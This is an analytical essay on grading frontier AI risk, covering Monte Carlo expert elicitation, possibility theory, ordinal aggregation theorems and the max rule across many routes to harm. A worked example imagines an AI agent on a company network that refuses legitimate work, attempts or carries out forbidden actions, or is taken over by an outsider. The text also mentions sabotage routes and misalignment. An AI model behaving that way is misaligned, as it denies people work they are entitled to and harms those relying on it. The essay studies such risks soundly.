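2. Break each scenario into quantities that someone could estimate: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that each stage of the attack succeeds, and the damage from a success.
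3. Estimate these quantities for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
4. Choose indicators of how much AI would help, such as scores on a benchmark.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change at a given score.
6. Combine the estimates into a distribution for the total harm.

The experts give a most likely value and an interval for each quantity. In the final step, called Monte Carlo simulation, a computer repeatedly draws a value for every quantity from its distribution and calculates the resulting harm. The result is a claim such as "an X% chance of more than $Y of damage a year".

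In an invented example, suppose that 20 criminal groups each attempt a certain attack five times a year. The attack has three stages, which succeed 50%, 40% and 10% of the time once the attackers reach them, so the whole attack succeeds 2% of the time (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1). The 100 attempts a year then lead to two successes on average. If each success causes $10 million in damage, the baseline is $20 million a year. Now suppose experts judge that a model with a certain benchmark score would raise the three success rates to 60%, 50% and 20%. The attack would then succeed 6% of the time, and the expected damage would be $60 million a year.

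This breakdown is already more useful than a grade. The estimate has tripled, mostly because the chance of success at the last stage doubled, so a developer would know where a safeguard would help most. A critic who thinks the model is harmless can point to the figure they think is wrong. With only a grade, the two might argue about whether the risk was "low" or "moderate" without finding out that they disagreed about the third stage.

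The figures are uncertain. Suppose the experts' 90% interval for each of the four main quantities (groups, attempts, overall chance of success and damage) runs from a third of the central estimate to three times it. If the errors are independent and the distributions are lognormal (symmetrical on a logarithmic scale), the 90% interval for the baseline runs from about $2 million to $180 million a year. If the experts err in the same direction on all four, the interval could be as wide as $250,000 to $1.6 billion. Experts who share a general view of AI may well err in the same direction, and a simulation that assumes independent errors would then produce an interval that is much too narrow.

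Murray and colleagues seem too optimistic in thinking that their use of intervals and simulation makes it possible to reach overall conclusions with high confidence. The simulation carries the experts' uncertainty through correctly only if their intervals reflect how unsure they are and someone has described how their errors are related, and it can't add a scenario that nobody thought of. The team acknowledges that there is little data on harm from AI against which to test such models, and that it started with cyberattacks partly because they are easier to quantify. It also says it has too few experts who know both AI and a particular danger, so it is also exploring language models as estimators, after comparing their answers with those of human experts.

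Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) hold in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that a developer should state its risk tolerance, the greatest risk it is willing to accept, as a probability and a severity. Otherwise, they argue, the developer still accepts some level of risk through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders can't examine that level or notice if it rises. They scored the published safety policies of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, and every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance.

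They complain that terms like "severe" and "acceptable" come with no measurable conditions, "quantitative or qualitative". A company could keep the words and answer much of this complaint by tying them to observable circumstances. The scores themselves need some caution. They depend on the weights and on the assessors' judgement, and they measure what a company has committed to on paper. Three of the people behind them also worked on the quantitative method, so the two papers are not independent support for using numbers. But the finding about tolerance is easy to confirm by reading the policies, and it matters for grades too, because a developer that has never said how much risk is too much can't show that "low" is low enough.

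### False precision

One of Kent's colleagues accused him of using artificial definitions to give language "a bogus precision". Goemans and colleagues avoided a numerical threshold for a similar reason. The argument is that if nobody has ever observed an event, the number isn't based on a frequency, and writing "0.01%" only makes a guess look like a measurement.

There is evidence that readers trust a judgement more when it comes with a number, as critics of false precision fear. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) describes a 1976 trial in which the US Defense Intelligence Agency put percentages beside its judgements, along with letters showing its confidence in the sources. The agency surveyed 750 readers and 128 replied. Most of them liked the percentages and felt more confident in the agency's information and judgement because of them, though the survey did not show that the percentages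 were accurate. The agency adopted the percentages and dropped the letters, which had aroused little enthusiasm.

The objection is strongest for very small probabilities. Bloomfield and Rushby, who have spent decades on the safety of critical software, stress that critical systems need orders of magnitude more confidence than everyday systems, and that everyday techniques do not become rigorous enough just by being applied to critical systems. If a kind of disaster has not happened in 30 years, and nothing relevant has changed in that time, one can be 95% confident that its probability is below about 10% a year. Lowering that limit to one in ten million a year by observation alone would take about 30 million years without a disaster. New AI models appear every few months, so even 30 years without a disaster would be weak evidence about the next model.

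A developer who claims a risk of one in ten million must therefore be relying on an argument, and the chance that the argument is wrong can easily be greater than the risk claimed. Aviation reached its low failure rates with long experience, much data, and systems that engineers understand in detail. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that nobody understands a learned model that well.

These objections to confident small numbers apply to words too. A developer who writes "very low" lacks the same frequency data and relies on the same fallible argument, and readers can add a further error by misinterpreting the word. Budescu and colleagues cite the IPCC's statement that recent temperatures were "very likely" higher than in any other 50-year period in the last 500 years. A quarter of their volunteers took this to mean a probability below 70%, but the researchers found it hard to believe that any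 of the scientists who wrote the statement thought the probability was that low.

A number can also be useful without a frequency behind it. A Soviet bloc invasion of Yugoslavia in 1951 would have been a one-off event, so the odds Kent's colleagues put on it were guesses. But those guesses exposed a disagreement that the phrase "serious possibility" had hidden. Frontier developers could get this benefit without publishing numbers by asking each assessor for a private estimate before the group settles on a grade. Mastrandrea and colleagues recommend something similar for the IPCC, because groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. They also warn that people stay too close to earlier estimates, which is a concern for any company that starts each new risk report from the grade in the last one.

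A range avoids most of both problems. "Between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000 a year" shows that the developer's estimate spans a factor of a hundred, and it still excludes 1%. The 2009 experiment suggests that readers notice the width. Volunteers who saw narrower ranges gave narrower ranges themselves, and their answers agreed with the IPCC's guidelines 39% of the time, compared with 22% for volunteers who saw wide ranges. Budescu and colleagues conclude that a statement should be as precise as the evidence for it, and that authors should be free to narrow the standard range for a word when they know more.

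Ranges can also mislead. Each end is a claim, and an assessor who picks the ends by feel has two unsupported numbers instead of one. The upper end matters most in a safety case, because the developer has to show that the risk is no greater than some limit. With decent evidence, the developer may be able to defend "no more than one in 1,000 a year" even when it can't defend a point estimate or a lower limit. Unlike the grade "very low", such a limit can also be used in probability calculations.

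The IPCC's guidance sets out six levels of knowledge and what authors should report at each. At the highest level, they give a full probability distribution. Lower down, they give a range, or an order of magnitude with a grade of confidence. At the lowest level, where scientists hardly understand the processes involved, authors describe the evidence and how far experts agree, without assigning a likelihood or a level of confidence. Under the guidance, they must not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know. Similarly, Kent reserved the word "possible", without any adjective, for important events whose odds nobody could estimate.

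Most AI risk scales have no entry for "don't know", so an assessor who doesn't know must still pick a grade. For many of the dangers in a frontier safety case, the truthful answer is probably more than "don't know" but less than a numerical range. The assessors can't defend numerical limits, but they have good reasons to think that one route to harm is less likely than another. They can therefore only rank the routes, and any rule for combining their grades has to work from that ranking alone.

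## Possibility theory on an ordinal scale

Possibility theory can represent uncertainty using only a ranking. It takes a maximum where probability theory adds, so the distance between grades doesn't matter. In *Possibility Theory as a Basis for Qualitative Decision Theory*, Dubois and Prade need only three operations on the scale: taking the higher of two grades, taking the lower, and reversing the scale. They also derive decision rules, but the basic theory covers only what to believe.

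### Possibility and necessity

The theory starts with a finite scale L of ordered grades and a set of states, which are the different ways things could turn out. Exactly one state will come true. An assessor gives each state *s* a grade π(*s*), called its possibility, which records how unsurprising the state would be. The highest grade means the state would be no surprise, and the lowest means the assessor rules it out.

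At least one state must get the highest grade, because something is going to happen. If every state on the list would be surprising, the assessor has either left one out or made contradictory judgements.

An event is a set of states, such as all the states in which someone gets hurt. Its possibility is the highest grade among them:

Π(A) = the maximum of π(*s*) over all states *s* in A

An event is no more surprising than the least surprising way for it to happen. An event that contains no states can't happen, so it gets the lowest possibility grade.

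Possibility alone doesn't express certainty. Rain and no rain tomorrow might both be entirely unsurprising, in which case the assessor is certain of neither. The theory therefore has another measure, necessity, which grades how certain an event is. It uses a map ν that reverses the scale, exchanging the highest grade with the lowest, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on:

N(A) = ν(Π(not A))

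In words, an event is certain to the extent that its opposite would be surprising.

These definitions lead to two equations and two inequalities:

Π(A or B) = max(Π(A), Π(B))

N(A and B) = min(N(A), N(B))

Π(A and B) ≤ min(Π(A), Π(B))

N(A or B) ≥ max(N(A), N(B))

The equation for Π(A or B) holds because "A or B" consists of the states in A together with those in B, so its highest grade is the higher of Π(A) and Π(B). For N(A and B), "A and B" fails when A fails or B fails, so the possibility of failure is the higher of Π(not A) and Π(not B). Reversing the scale turns this into the lower of N(A) and N(B).

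The possibility of "A and B" can't exceed either Π(A) or Π(B), because every state in "A and B" belongs to both events. But it can be much lower than both, since rain and no rain may each have the highest possibility, while both together have the lowest. N(A or B) can also exceed both N(A) and N(B). In the same example, an assessor is certain of neither rain nor dry weather, but wholly certain that it will be one or the other.

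The grades of two events therefore determine the possibility that at least one occurs and the necessity that both occur. They don't determine the possibility that both occur or the necessity that at least one occurs, so the assessor has to work those out from the individual states.

### An AI agent with six possible outcomes

Suppose a company is about to let an AI agent write and run code on its internal network. Its assessors use five grades: none, low, medium, high and full. The map ν swaps none with full and low with high, and leaves medium unchanged. The assessors list six ways a task could turn out.

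| State | Outcome of the task | Possibility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent does the work correctly | full |
| 2 | The agent makes a mistake that does no serious harm | full |
| 3 | The agent refuses to do legitimate work | high |
| 4 | The agent attempts a forbidden action but does no serious harm | medium |
| 5 | The agent carries out a forbidden action and does serious harm | low |
| 6 | An outsider takes control of the agent and does serious harm | low |

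Only states 5 and 6 are harmful, so "safe" is the event that one of the other four occurs. The grades for some events are as follows.

| Event | States | Possibility | Necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harm | 5, 6 | low | none |
| Safe | 1, 2, 3, 4 | full | high |
| The agent itself attempts something forbidden | 4, 5 | medium | none |
| The agent attempts nothing forbidden | 1, 2, 3, 6 | full | medium |

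The possibility of serious harm is the higher of two grades, both low, so it is low. Reversing that grade on the scale gives "safe" a necessity of high. The necessity that the agent will attempt nothing forbidden is only medium, so the assessors are more certain that a task will be safe than that the agent will behave. The necessity of both together is medium, the lower of the two.

On this scale, "high certainty of safety" and "low possibility of harm" mean the same thing. The first phrase may sound more reassuring, but switching to it adds no evidence.

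The example is a case of a general rule. For any grade λ, "safe" is certain to at least λ exactly when every harmful state has a possibility of ν(λ) or lower. The proof takes three steps:

1. By definition, N(safe) ≥ λ means that ν(Π(harm)) ≥ λ.
2. Reversing both sides turns this into Π(harm) ≤ ν(λ).
3. Π(harm) is the highest grade among the harmful states, so it is at most ν(λ) exactly when each of them is.

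To claim high certainty, the company needs to show that each harmful state is graded low or none. Different teams could work on different states, and a very good result on one could not make up for a bad result on another. If better monitoring lowered state 5 from low to none, the certainty of "safe" would remain high, because state 6 would still be low. The number of harmful states doesn't affect the result either, which is the main worry about using the theory when there are many routes to harm.

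The rule covers only the states on the list, and this list omits the state in which the agent does serious harm through an honest mistake. If the assessors add that state and grade it medium, the certainty of "safe" drops from high to medium, even though no other judgement has changed.

The assessors would also need a state for harm that comes about in a way nobody has thought of, much like the novel attacks in the template by Goemans and colleagues. If they have no idea how surprising such harm would be, they have to grade it as fully possible, which leaves them with no certainty of safety. They may have reasons for a lower grade, such as long experience with similar agents. But they would have to give those reasons, since the grade for this one state could easily decide the conclusion.

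### Expressing total ignorance

An assessor who knows nothing about the outcome gives every state the highest possibility grade, full. Any event that contains at least one state then also has full possibility, and any event that leaves out at least one state has a necessity of none. In the example, harm and safety would both be fully possible and neither would be at all certain. The assessor can therefore express "don't know" without a special grade for it.

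A single probability can't do this. Suppose the assessor gives each of the six states a probability of one in six. The probability of serious harm is then one in three, a definite and alarming claim from someone who professes to know nothing. It also depends on how the assessor divided up the states. If the assessor split state 6 into two, one for criminals and one for foreign governments, equal probabilities would raise the chance of harm from 33% to 43%.

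No probability distribution, equal or unequal, can represent total ignorance about three or more states. A totally ignorant assessor should have no reason to think any uncertain event more likely than another, so each state would need the same probability *p*. But "state 1 or state 2" is also an uncertain event, so its probability of 2*p* would have to equal *p*. That makes *p* zero, and the probabilities of the states would no longer add up to one.

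Defenders of probability can reply that total ignorance is rare, and that a set of probabilities can represent ignorance where a single one cannot. They can also reply that a company still has to decide whether to deploy, and that if it deploys, it is acting as though the chance of harm were small enough. These are good replies, but a safety case has to set out what the evidence supports, and it would be misleading to report a one-in-three chance of harm that came only from the number of outcomes listed.

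Possibility theory also keeps doubt about safety separate from belief in danger. Some state always has the highest possibility grade, so at least one of a claim and its negation must be fully possible, and the assessor can't be even slightly certain of both. But the assessor can be certain of neither, in which case both have a necessity of "none". With a single probability, a lower chance that the system is safe means a higher chance that it is dangerous. A regulator could use the necessity grades to tell whether a developer lacks evidence or has evidence of harm.

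### From potential surprise to fuzzy sets

The English economist G. L. S. Shackle had proposed a similar approach by the 1940s. He thought probability unsuitable for one-off business decisions, so he graded each outcome by its "potential surprise", the surprise a person would expect to feel if it happened. Dubois and Prade's *Practical Methods for Constructing Possibility Distributions* treats Shackle's grades as degrees of impossibility, which makes possibility the same scale reversed.

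The philosopher David Lewis reached a related idea in 1973 while studying statements about what would have happened if things had been different. He ranked possible worlds by how similar they are to the actual one. One event is more possible than another if it happens in some world closer to ours than any world in which the other happens. An event's rank therefore depends only on the closest world in which it happens, just as in possibility theory it depends only on the least surprising state in which it happens. According to *An Ordinal View of Independence with Application to Plausible Reasoning* (2013), a system of nested spheres of states is equivalent to a grading of the states by possibility.

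The name "possibility theory" comes from a 1978 paper by Lotfi Zadeh, the inventor of fuzzy sets, which are sets that things can belong to by degrees. Zadeh was interested in vague language, such as a report that an outage lasted "a few hours". Given that report, three hours is fully possible, ten hours is less possible, and a hundred hours is impossible. Zadeh expressed these degrees of possibility as numbers from 0 to 1. Dubois and Prade developed the theory further, both with numbers and with grades that have only an order.

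### Numerical possibility theory

The numerical and ordinal versions share many formulas, but they support different conclusions. In one common numerical version, possibility and necessity are limits on an unknown probability:

N(A) ≤ P(A) ≤ Π(A)

If the possibility of harm is 0.01, the probability of harm is at most 1%. Engineers use this numerical version for calculations. *Sampling-Based Possibility Theory for Engineering Analysis Under Uncertainty* (Könecke, Schneider and Hanss, 2025) applies it to a challenge set by NASA and the company DNV. The task was to infer the hidden parameters of a simulated system from its outputs and predict its behaviour. The paper describes its results as deliberately cautious.

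An ordinal grade of "low" does not set an upper limit on probability. An assessor could code the five grades as 0, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 1, but the code 0.1 would not mean that the probability is below 10%. A report that gives a possibility of "0.1" should make clear whether the number is an upper limit on probability or only a label.

Turning labels into upper limits on probability requires estimating the combined probability of states. If states 5 and 6 both have a numerical possibility of 0.01, the max rule gives harm as a whole a possibility of 0.01. This means that the two states together have a probability of at most 1%. Separate limits of 1% for each state would not establish this, since the total could be 2%.

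Some corrections also require numbers. Könecke and colleagues report that taking the minimum of several quantities' possibilities does not always give results consistent with the underlying probabilities. For *m* quantities, they prefer the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*, where *p* is the lowest possibility. With two quantities and a lowest possibility of 0.1, this gives 0.19, which is also the chance that at least one of two independent events happens if each has a 10% chance. To apply this formula to grades such as low and medium, someone would first have to decide what numbers they stand for.

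The two versions also differ in how they handle new information. *Pertinent Information retrieval based on Possibilistic Bayesian network* (2012) gives the general formula:

Π(A and B) = Π(A given B) ∗ Π(B)

The symbol ∗ stands for the minimum in the ordinal version and for multiplication in the numerical one. Suppose the company learns that its agent has attempted something forbidden, so that only states 4 and 5 remain. The possibility of an attempt was medium, and the possibility of a forbidden action that does serious harm was low. With the minimum, the possibility of harm given the attempt must be low, because low is the only grade whose minimum with medium is low. With multiplication, if low and medium stood for 0.1 and 0.5, the possibility of harm would double from 0.1 to 0.1/0.5 = 0.2.

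The ordinal result seems wrong for a safety case. News of a forbidden action should make the company more worried about this task, yet the grade for harm doesn't change. The order of the grades doesn't show how far low is below medium, so assessors can't use the rule to calculate how much more possible the harm has become. After an incident, they would do better to grade the states again than to rely on the rule.

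### Why maximum and minimum

One argument for the max rule assumes that an assessor can rank all events by how possible they are, and accepts that if A is at least as possible as B, then "A or C" is at least as possible as "B or C" for any C. Now let C be A. "A or A" is just A, so A is at least as possible as "A or B". But "A or B" happens whenever A does, so it can't be less possible than A. A and "A or B" are therefore equally possible, which is the max rule.

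*An Ordinal View of Independence with Application to Plausible Reasoning* reports that Dubois proved in 1986 that possibility measures are the only functions that strictly agree with rankings of this kind, and that at least one always does. The argument is valid, but a critic can reject the principle. Rankings by probability satisfy it only when C can't happen together with A or B, so for them the argument can't substitute A for C. Anyone who thinks two separate dangers are worse than one has a reason to object to that substitution.

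The other argument doesn't depend on that principle. It begins with the fact that the numbers attached to ordinal grades are arbitrary. A relabelling φ replaces them with other numbers in the same order. If a rule F combines several grades into one on the same scale, relabelling the inputs should simply relabel the result:

F(φ(*x*₁), …, φ(*x*ₙ)) = φ(F(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ))

Averages fail this test. *Invariance Leads to the Interval Character of Ordinal Statistical Characteristics* (Orlov, 1995) describes a survey in which high-school students in two cities rated how attractive they found various professions. The average ratings seemed to differ between the cities, but the differences were insignificant when the analysis used medians.

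For two inputs, it is fairly easy to find every rule that passes. The proof assumes that the scale is an open interval of the number line, so there is always room for another grade and there is no lowest or highest grade.

1. *The result must be one of the inputs.* Suppose F combines 2 and 5 into 3. Choose a relabelling that leaves 2 and 5 alone but moves 3 to 4. The inputs are unchanged, so F must still give 3. But relabelling the result gives 4, which is a contradiction. The same reasoning excludes every result other than 2 and 5.
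2. *The choice must be the same for all pairs in the same order.* Suppose F combines 2 and 5 into 5, the larger input. Some relabelling turns 2 and 5 into any other pair whose first member is smaller, and it turns the result into the larger member of that pair. So F always picks the larger input when the first is smaller.
3. *Only four rules remain.* F also makes one fixed choice for all pairs whose first member is larger. If the inputs are equal, the result is their common value. The two fixed choices give four combinations: always the larger input, always the smaller, always the first, or always the second.

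A rule that treats both inputs alike must therefore be the maximum or the minimum. The theorem doesn't determine which to use, because that depends on whether either event alone can cause the harm or both are required.

With more inputs, a rule can use both operations. If harm occurs when safeguards 1 and 2 both fail, or whenever safeguard 3 fails, the rule max(min(*x*₁, *x*₂), *x*₃) passes the test. The median of three grades also passes. But so do some odd rules, such as taking the most common grade and breaking ties by choosing the lowest of the tied grades. That rule combines 2, 5 and 5 into 5. If one of the 5s rises to 6, all three grades tie and the result falls to 2, so the overall grade improves when one danger gets worse.

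To exclude such rules, mathematicians also require either that the rule be continuous, so that a slight change in an input never makes the result jump, or that raising an input never lowers the result. Marichal and Mesiar (2009) collect the main theorems in *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale*.

| Scales | Other conditions | Rules that survive every relabelling |
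|---|---|---|
| One shared scale for inputs and result, without fixed ends | Continuous, or never falls when an input rises | Inputs combined by min and max, including any single input |
| One shared scale for inputs and result, without fixed ends | Continuous, and treats all inputs alike | The lowest input, the second lowest, and so on up to the highest |
| One shared scale for inputs, another for the result | Continuous | A combination by min and max, then relabelled or reversed; or a constant |
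| A separate scale for each input, another for the result | Continuous | A single input, relabelled or reversed; or a constant |

Orlov published the result for rules that treat all inputs alike in 1974. Sergei Ovchinnikov extended it to continuous rules that may treat inputs differently, and proved it for a broad class of ordered sets as well as for numbers. The test is weaker when a rule's output has its own scale. Relabelling the inputs may then change the outputs but must not reverse a comparison between two of them. *The connection between mean quantities and admissible transformations of scale* (Orlov, 1981) introduced this version, and *On Order Invariant Synthesizing Functions* (Marichal, 2002) described all the continuous rules that satisfy it on any interval.

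The choice of extra condition matters for possibility theory, because the ends of its scale have fixed meanings. Marichal gives a counterexample for such scales, a rule that returns the highest grade if any input has it and otherwise returns the lowest input. This rule survives every relabelling that keeps the ends in place, and its result never falls when an input rises. On the five-grade scale, it would combine low and high into low, but low and full into full. Requiring continuity excludes it. Two constant rules also survive these relabellings, one that always gives the top grade and one that always gives the bottom grade.

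Real risk scales have a handful of grades rather than a continuous range, which weakens the argument for min and max. A developer with one permanent five-grade scale can combine two grades using any table it likes, and there are 5²⁵ (about 300 million billion) possible tables. Such a table could include the rule "low and low make medium", which is clear on that scale.

Suppose a rule combines low and low into medium, and the developer later inserts a new grade between low and medium. The order of the grades doesn't determine whether low and low should now give medium or the new grade. Marichal and Mesiar (2004), in *Aggregation on Finite Ordinal Scales by Scale Independent Functions*, prove that the rules with a consistent version on every finite scale are exactly those that still hold when the grades are relabelled. For such rules, continuity means that moving one input to a neighbouring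 grade moves the result by at most one grade.

A developer may therefore use a table that isn't based on min and max, but the table contains judgements about how far apart the grades are. Two low dangers might make a medium one, but the developer would need evidence for that beyond the ranking of the dangers.

The theorem about separate scales is much more restrictive. S.-R. Kim proved it in 1990 for scales that cover the whole number line, and Marichal extended it to other intervals. Even the maximum fails when the inputs have unrelated scales. Suppose one danger has likelihood 2 and severity 3, and another has likelihood 4 and severity 1. The maximum ranks the second danger higher, by 4 to 3. If we change the severity grades 1 and 3 to 1 and 5, which keeps their order, the maximum ranks the first danger higher, by 5 to 4. Combining likelihood with severity by min or max therefore requires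 commensurability, the assumption that both sets of grades can be compared on one scale.

The same problem can arise when all the grades describe likelihood. A company's cybersecurity and biosecurity teams may both use the word "low", but if each has ranked only its own dangers, their scales are unrelated and the higher of their two grades has no clear meaning. The teams need to compare dangers across the two fields and agree which grades match before anyone applies the max rule.

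## Many routes to harm: taking the highest grade

Suppose a developer's teams agree on one likelihood scale, and any one of several routes is enough to cause a harm. The max rule gives the harm the grade of its most likely route. This corresponds to the lower Fréchet bound on the probability that at least one route occurs, so the rule never overstates the harm's overall likelihood if the individual routes are graded correctly.

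Taking the highest grade can badly understate the total risk. With *n* routes, the total probability of harm can be up to *n* times the highest probability for any single route. Understating the risk is dangerous in a safety case, because the developer needs to show that the risk is below some limit.

### Eight routes, ten routes and a hundred

Suppose each route has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing the harm in a given year. The totals below are for eight routes (the number Anthropic listed for sabotage in February 2026), ten routes and a hundred routes.

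| Routes | Highest single route | Total if independent | Total if no two can happen together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 in 10,000 | 7.997 in 10,000 | 8 in 10,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 9.996 in 10,000 | 10 in 10,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 99.5 in 10,000 | 100 in 10,000 |

The last two columns are almost the same because independent events this unlikely rarely coincide.

Now suppose the developer uses an order-of-magnitude scale, on which neighbouring grades differ by a factor of ten. "Very low" runs from 1 in 10,000 up to, but not including, 1 in 1,000, and "low" runs from there up to 1 in 100. If each route has a probability of 1 in 10,000, eight routes come to 8 in 10,000, which is still very low, so the max rule gives the right grade. Ten mutually exclusive routes come to exactly 1 in 1,000, which is low. Ten independent routes fall just short of that, and eleven exceed it. A hundred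 routes come to about 1 in 100, the border between "low" and the next grade up.

These routes are all at the bottom of their grade. If each had a chance of 3 in 10,000, which is still graded very low, four of them would be enough to raise the total to low. At 6 in 10,000, two would be enough. A reader who knows only that there are eight very low routes can't tell which case applies. The total could be as small as 1 in 10,000, if the routes only ever happen together, or almost as large as 8 in 1,000.

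A developer could cautiously correct for multiple routes by raising the highest grade one step for two to ten routes and two steps for 11 to 100. For example, every very low route has a probability below 1 in 1,000, so ten of them together must be below 1 in 100, which is at most one grade higher. A hundred can be at most two grades higher. This correction will often overstate the risk, but it gives an upper limit. It requires only the upper end of each grade and a fixed factor of ten between grades. A purely ordinal scale has no such factor, so there is no way to tell from it how many very low routes add up to a low one.

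### Splitting one hazard into ten

Splitting one hazard into several can also lower the overall grade. Suppose a developer estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance that outsiders steal a model and cause a disaster with it, which counts as low. An analyst then divides this hazard by type of attacker into ten hazards of 1 in 10,000 each. All ten count as very low, so the max rule now grades the whole as very low, although the model, the attackers and the defences haven't changed.

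*Safety Risk Matrices*, the UK Ministry of Defence's guidance on tables that grade accidents by likelihood and severity, calls this "accident splitting". It notes that no single level of detail is correct for listing safety issues, so different analysts can get different results for the same system. It also warns that experts who know how the table works may lean towards estimates that attract less scrutiny from managers, whether or not they mean to. Splitting also reduces scrutiny, even if nobody changes an estimate.

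Splitting a route into narrower ones to get a lower highest grade need not be dishonest. A developer who studies ten kinds of attacker separately has probably thought harder than one who grades theft as a whole, and would get a better grade partly because of the split. Comparing two developers by their highest grades could then amount to comparing how finely they divided their lists. Adding a route that nobody had considered, however, can raise the highest grade but never lower it.

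An analyst who uses possibility theory consistently can't split an event into parts that all have a lower grade than the whole. If the possibility of theft as a whole is graded "low", at least one of its ten parts must also be graded "low". An analyst who lowers all ten is sorting events into bands of probability instead of grading how surprising each event would be.

A developer can guard against this by grading the whole harm directly as well as its parts. If every part gets a lower grade than the whole, the developer should keep the higher grade unless examining the parts produced new evidence. This check requires people to judge the whole harm without adding up its parts, which is hard for anything as broad as "catastrophe caused by misalignment".

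### When the highest grade is enough

The max rule gives the exact total probability when the less likely routes happen only in cases where the most likely one does too. It is nearly right when the routes all depend on one rare condition. Suppose ten routes all require a model to have acquired some dangerous goal, which has a 1 in 5,000 chance, and each route then leads to harm half the time. Each route has a probability of 1 in 10,000, but the total can't exceed 1 in 5,000, because without the goal there is no harm. The max rule therefore understates the total by at most a factor of two, compared with ten for routes that exclude each other. Some routes to harm from misalignment may well share a cause like this, but the developer has to argue that they do. Routes that begin with an honest mistake or an outside attacker would not share it.

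The rule also works well when one route is much more likely than all the others. If one route has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and nine others have 1 in 100,000 each, the total probability is at most 1.09 in 1,000.

Sometimes an assessment doesn't need the total risk. The UK Ministry of Defence recommends its tables for an early, rough sorting of safety issues, so that people deal with the worst ones first, and the highest grade is what matters for that. OpenAI's 2023 rule can be defended in a similar way, since one high score was enough to block deployment. But the rule doesn't establish that a model with middling scores in four categories is safe.

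### Big-stepped probabilities

Likelier possibilities always dominate in this way when each state is more probable than all the less probable states put together. Paul Snow studied this condition in *Diverse confidence levels in a probabilistic semantics for conditional logics* (1999), and Benferhat, Dubois and Prade called probabilities that meet it "big-stepped" in *Possibilistic and Standard Probabilistic Semantics of Conditional Knowledge Bases* (1999).

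*Ordinal and Probabilistic Representations of Acceptance* (Dubois, Fargier and Prade, 2004) gives the example of five states with probabilities 0.6, 0.3, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01. Each probability is larger than the sum of those after it. For example, 0.3 is larger than the last three combined, which total 0.1. If two events have no states in common, the one containing the most likely state is therefore always more probable, so ranking the events by their highest grade gives the same order as ranking them by probability. The highest grade still understates an event's total probability, but never by more than a factor of two.

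Taking the highest grade depends on a principle called negligibility: if A is more likely than B and also more likely than C, then A is more likely than "B or C". Ordinary probabilities often violate it. If A has a 40% chance and B and C have 30% each, A is more likely than either one but less likely than "B or C".

If routes to harm that share a grade are equally probable, three such routes are enough to violate the condition, because any two of them together are more probable than the third. Dubois and colleagues prove that, under the condition, at most two states can be equally likely, and those two must be the least likely.

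If a grade covers a range of probabilities, a few routes could share it and still have big-stepped probabilities. Suppose the two least likely routes each have a probability of one unit. The third must then exceed two units, the fourth four, the fifth eight and the sixth sixteen. At most five routes therefore fit within a grade that spans a factor of ten, and eight routes would have to span a factor of more than 64. Even with five, a reader can't tell from the shared grade whether the probabilities are spaced this way.

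Dubois and Fargier (2012), in *A Unified Framework for Order-of-Magnitude Confidence Relations*, use a looser definition that allows ties, in which each state has to outweigh only the states strictly less likely than it. Eight equal routes can meet this condition. So can a set of states that are all equally likely, because none of them has a less likely state to outweigh, although Dubois and Fargier leave open whether the term should apply to such a case.

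The max rule still fails under the looser definition, because the number of states matters. When the most likely states in two events have the same grade, the event with more states in that grade is more probable. If the numbers are equal, the comparison moves to the next grade down, and so on. Eight routes graded very low are therefore more probable together than one such route, but the max rule would treat the two cases as a tie.

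If every state in a grade has the same probability, a scale with a factor of ten between grades meets the looser condition as long as no grade contains more than nine states. Nine states one grade down have a combined probability 0.9 times that of a single state in the grade above, nine states two grades down add another 0.09, and the total never reaches one. Ten states one grade down would be as probable together as the single state above them.

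A simple improvement to published ratings would be to report the highest grade together with the number of routes that have it. If two models both have "low" as their highest grade, but one has a single low route and the other has six, this method ranks the second as riskier. The comparison uses only the order of the grades and the assumption that one route at a given grade outweighs all routes at lower grades. It would have distinguished GPT-4o, which was rated medium in one category, from a model rated medium in all four. The method can rank models, but it can't determine whether six low routes amount to a moderate risk.

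The max rule also hides improvements, which Dubois and Fargier call the "drowning effect". In the earlier example of an AI agent on a company network, two harmful states were both graded low, so ruling out one left the grade for harm unchanged. Dubois and Fargier describe a method that removes whatever two events have in common and compares only the rest. Under this method, harm through either state is strictly more likely than harm through one alone, so ruling out one state counts as an improvement. The drawback is that A can tie with B, and B with C, while A still ranks above C.

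### The lottery paradox

The max rule for "or" has a counterpart for "and". In possibility theory, an assessor who is highly certain that each route will not cause harm is equally certain that no route will. Beliefs that can always be combined in this way are "closed under 'and'". Ordinary logic requires this of anything people take as true, but several statements can each be highly probable without their combination being highly probable.

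The philosopher Henry Kyburg illustrated the conflict with the lottery paradox, published in 1961. Suppose a lottery has a million tickets and one winner. Each ticket has a 99.9999% chance of losing, so it seems reasonable to accept that ticket 1 will lose, that ticket 2 will lose, and so on for every ticket. Together, these beliefs imply that every ticket will lose, which is false. *Probabilistic Acceptance* (2013) points out that a stricter standard for acceptance doesn't help, because for any required probability of 1 − ε, a lottery with about 1/ε tickets recreates the problem. If the standard is 99.9%, a thousand tickets are enough.

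Unlike a lottery, where one ticket must win, a set of routes to harm may lead to no harm at all, but the risk still adds up across them. If a thousand independent routes each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing harm, an assessor can be 99.9% sure that each one is safe, while the chance that at least one causes harm is 63%. Safety cases list far fewer routes but must meet much stricter limits. If the total risk must stay below 1 in 1,000, eleven independent routes can exceed that limit even if each passes a test of 1 in 10,000.

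Many attempts to solve the paradox restrict what a person may accept. One approach adds beliefs one at a time and rejects any that would contradict the earlier ones. *Probabilistic Acceptance* objects that the result then depends on the order. In the lottery, the person comes to believe that every ticket but the last will lose, and therefore that the last will win. *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) develops an alternative from the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb, in which a person's strongest belief must stay probable given any new information compatible with it. "Ticket 1 will lose" fails this test, because its probability would drop to 50% if the person learned that the winner was ticket 1 or ticket 2. The approach avoids the contradiction by not accepting that any particular ticket will lose.

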